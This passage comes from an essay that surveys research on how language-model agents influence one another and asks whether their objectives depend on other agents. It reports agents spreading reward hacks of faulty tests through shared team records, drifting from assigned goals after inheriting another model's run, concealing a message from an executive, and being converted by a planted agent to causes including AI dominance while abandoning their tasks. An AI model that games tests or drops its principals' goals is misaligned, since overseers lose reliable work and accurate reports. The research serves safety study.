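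Whether misconduct would work had only a small effect on what the models did. If the models had been pursuing some end, it should have had a large effect, since hiding a message is pointless if the executive will get the news anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues treat the result as some evidence that the models responded more to prominent parts of the story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that the situations often mentioned whether misconduct would work less prominently than the conflicts, and that nobody knows what the models believed about it. Some models also said they suspected a test, which could have affected their conduct. The researchers conclude that the study gives no direct evidence on the deeper questions about what models are trying to achieve, because it did not distinguish between explicit accounts of the models' beliefs and ends.

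### Answers that follow other models' answers

Much of the research on how AI systems influence one another measures what they say. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values, such as true friendship and social power. A language model scored the answers from 0, for complete rejection of the value, to 10, for complete endorsement. The model under test first read the answers of five other agents, some of which had instructions to take an extreme position. Liu and colleagues then fitted the line

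y = βx + c,

where x is the average score of the other agents and y is the score of the model under test. The slope β, which they call susceptibility, is 0 if the model ignores the others and 1 if it moves as far as they do.

| Model | Average β over 56 values | Predicted fall in its score if the others' average falls by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 2.8 |
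| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 | 1.6 |

Susceptibility also varied between values. Qwen3-8B's answers about friendship and self-discipline changed little, while those about preserving its public image changed a lot. This affects how far an influence spreads through a group. Liu and colleagues arranged agents in layers, each of which read the previous layer's answers, and altered only the first layer's answers. The disturbance lasted for a value with a β of 0.98 but soon faded for one with a β of 0.28. If every layer passed on exactly a fraction β of the disturbance, 94 per cent would remain after three layers in the first case and 2 per cent in the second.

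Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether a model's answers depend on who the other agents are. They gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Without any group labels, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3 per cent of trials. This rose to 16.7 per cent when the others appeared to belong to the model's own group, and fell to 7.6 per cent when they appeared to belong to another. The groups were AI systems and humans, different families of models, or "Group Blue" and "Group Green". When the researchers added a participant from the other group who gave the right answer, the models followed their own group's wrong answer more often, in 21.4 per cent of trials.

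A model that was only trying to be right might reasonably treat seven matching answers as evidence, but it would have no reason to trust Group Blue more than Group Green. The results therefore suggest a conditional tendency to agree with one's own group. The models would probably not reason their way towards this as a goal, however, because most of the group effects disappeared when Soffer and colleagues asked them to reason before answering. The rate of conformity without labels also halved, to 6.7 per cent.

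Influence can be much stronger when another agent gives reasons. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven models classify short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, each saw the other's label and explanation and classified the text again. The researchers used ten repetitions to estimate how far the probability of each label had moved. On a scale from 0 for no influence to 1 for the largest possible shift, most pairs of the larger models scored above 0.5. The shift depended more on which model received the explanation than on which model gave it. Some models occasionally became more likely to choose their own label after seeing the opposite one.

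Gemma 27B, the most susceptible listener, almost always gave the same label in every repetition when it worked alone. A model's consistency when working alone is therefore a poor guide to whether its answers will hold when it interacts with others. But Soffer et al. and Laustsen et al. measured answers to factual or linguistic questions, and a model can change such an answer while still aiming to get it right. Liu et al. asked about values, which are closer to goals, but a model's answer to such a question may differ from what it does when it has a task.

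### Taking over another agent's work

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied how models continue a task that a weaker model has already begun to get wrong. The models managed investments in a simulated stock market. They were instructed to maximise profit but received messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. Drift was the fraction of the money in stocks that did not suit the assigned goal, so an agent with 70 per cent in profitable stocks and 30 per cent in low-emission ones would have a drift of 0.3.

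Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to the profit goal. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not drifted on their own, moved further from the assigned goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it.

The pattern does not always look like a new objective. In one version, where the assigned goal switched from low emissions to profit, several models identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but the models may equally have failed to work out that the new goal required selling those stocks. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, offers some evidence that the goal itself can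 change, because the goals that models stated at the end of a run closely matched how far they had drifted. But the models might have inferred those goals from the record of their actions.

Another experiment by Menon and colleagues suggests that the effect does not require other agents. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers instructed it to pursue low emissions instead. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, even though the earlier actions on record were its own. A version that reasoned before acting usually switched. The effect seems to depend on the record of earlier actions, regardless of who took them.

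### Cheating in teams

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on how models behave among other agents, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent was a separate session with one of six commercial language models, and had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that a correct program would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code specially to pass the test, and to report the problem if they could not finish the task honestly. Many agents also saw a shared record of their teammates' programs, in which a program counted as "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests.

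The following results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
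| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

In the experiment that produced the 94 per cent figure, the cheats came from live teammates. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both the teammate and the agent more likely to cheat. Vaid controlled for this in later experiments by planting the same cheat in the record and changing one detail at a time, and the effect remained. The effect appeared in all the OpenAI models but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

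Vaid considers two explanations, that an accepted cheat acts as permission and that it shows agents a method they would not have found. Permission clearly plays a part. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, even though they had seen no cheat. In the same experiment, agents in teams with an empty record who had not read this cheated in 4 of 68. Seeing a method probably matters too, since many agents copied cheats that the record had marked as rejected.

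Both explanations are compatible with a fixed objective. If an agent aims to do whatever the people in charge will accept, an accepted cheat changes its belief about what they accept. If it aims to pass the tests, it learns from the cheat how to pass them. In either case, the agent behaves very differently but has the same objective, like the bluffing mouse when a rival appears.

Vaid also tested whether cheating carries over to new tasks. Agents started a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. The cheating persisted in a sense, since no teammate was cheating any more, but the text of the first problem was still in the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates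 were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the effect disappeared without the text, so the results fit an effect of what the agent has read better than a lasting change in the model.

Vaid put agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the programs of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the rest, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. When the honest agents said nothing, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the following three rounds. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so whether cheating spreads seems to depend heavily on the task.

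Outside the laboratory, it is harder to distinguish influence from an existing tendency. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used a message board to share ways of cheating. They would probably not have found the board unless they had already been exploring how to cheat, so reading it may have encouraged something they were doing anyway. Vaid's planted records avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which agents see the cheat.

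### Goals that agents pass on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring goals. The researchers tested whether one agent could persuade others to adopt an aim and pass it on. Six agents shared a coding project, and one had secret instructions to promote a cause, such as the welfare of whales or AI dominance over humans. That agent could only send messages. At the end, the researchers warned the agents that they were about to lose their memory of the conversation and let them write a last entry in a file that would survive. They counted an agent as a convert only if this file clearly advocated the cause.

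Some agents acted on the causes they adopted instead of only repeating slogans. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale welfare and began a project to preserve whale sounds. In another, agents abandoned their assigned task so they could serve the cause of AI dominance. Harmful causes generally spread less well than harmless ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to AI dominance, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were not. Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions prevented nearly all conversions.

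A file that advocates a cause is better evidence of an adopted goal than an answer to a questionnaire, particularly if the agent also drops its old task. It still isn't proof, since an agent may write what its teammates seem to expect. A good test would be to restart the agent with the file but without the teammates, give it an unrelated task, and see whether it still tries to help whales, including in ways nobody had suggested.

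If it did, the goal would have persisted after the other agents were gone. Whether that would be a changed objective depends on whether we count the file as part of the agent. If we do, the agent has changed. If the agent is only the network and its activations, the file is just more text that it reads, and the old conditional objective still describes the agent.

### The premise that constitutive dependence needs

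Together, these studies provide strong evidence that other agents affect how a model behaves. Experimenters changed what the other agents had said or done, left the model's weights alone, and saw large changes in its answers and actions. The evidence that its goals changed is weaker, but agents have taken up causes from one another, which makes it plausible that goals sometimes change too.

In all of these studies, other agents affected the model by changing what it read, which changed its activations. Models that interacted with different agents therefore differed internally, so the studies do not show constitutive dependence, in which an agent's objective consists partly in its present relations to other agents. That conclusion needs the further premise that two agents with the same weights and activations can have different objectives because the agents around them differ.

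Rajcic and Søgaard come close to this premise when they propose that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, and that researchers should study how goal-directed behaviour emerges from interaction. But a pattern can emerge from interaction even when each participant's goal is intrinsic to it. For example, a queue forms only when several people want to be served, but each person's wish to be served is still her own.

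Another way to support the premise is to attribute the objective to the group. A team of agents might reliably work towards a result that no member represents, and the team's objective would then depend on all its members. But the members are parts of the team, so the team's objective depends on them as a car's speed depends on its engine, and it does not follow that any one agent's objective depends on the others.

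Vaid's planted records suggest a direct way to test intuitions about the premise. Suppose one agent exchanges messages with live teammates while its duplicate receives the same messages from a recording. At every step they have the same weights and activations, and they write the same code. Anyone who accepts the premise can say that only the first agent shares an aim with teammates, since sharing requires someone to share with. But if both agents are trying to get their code accepted, the duplicate has the same objective even though it has no teammates.
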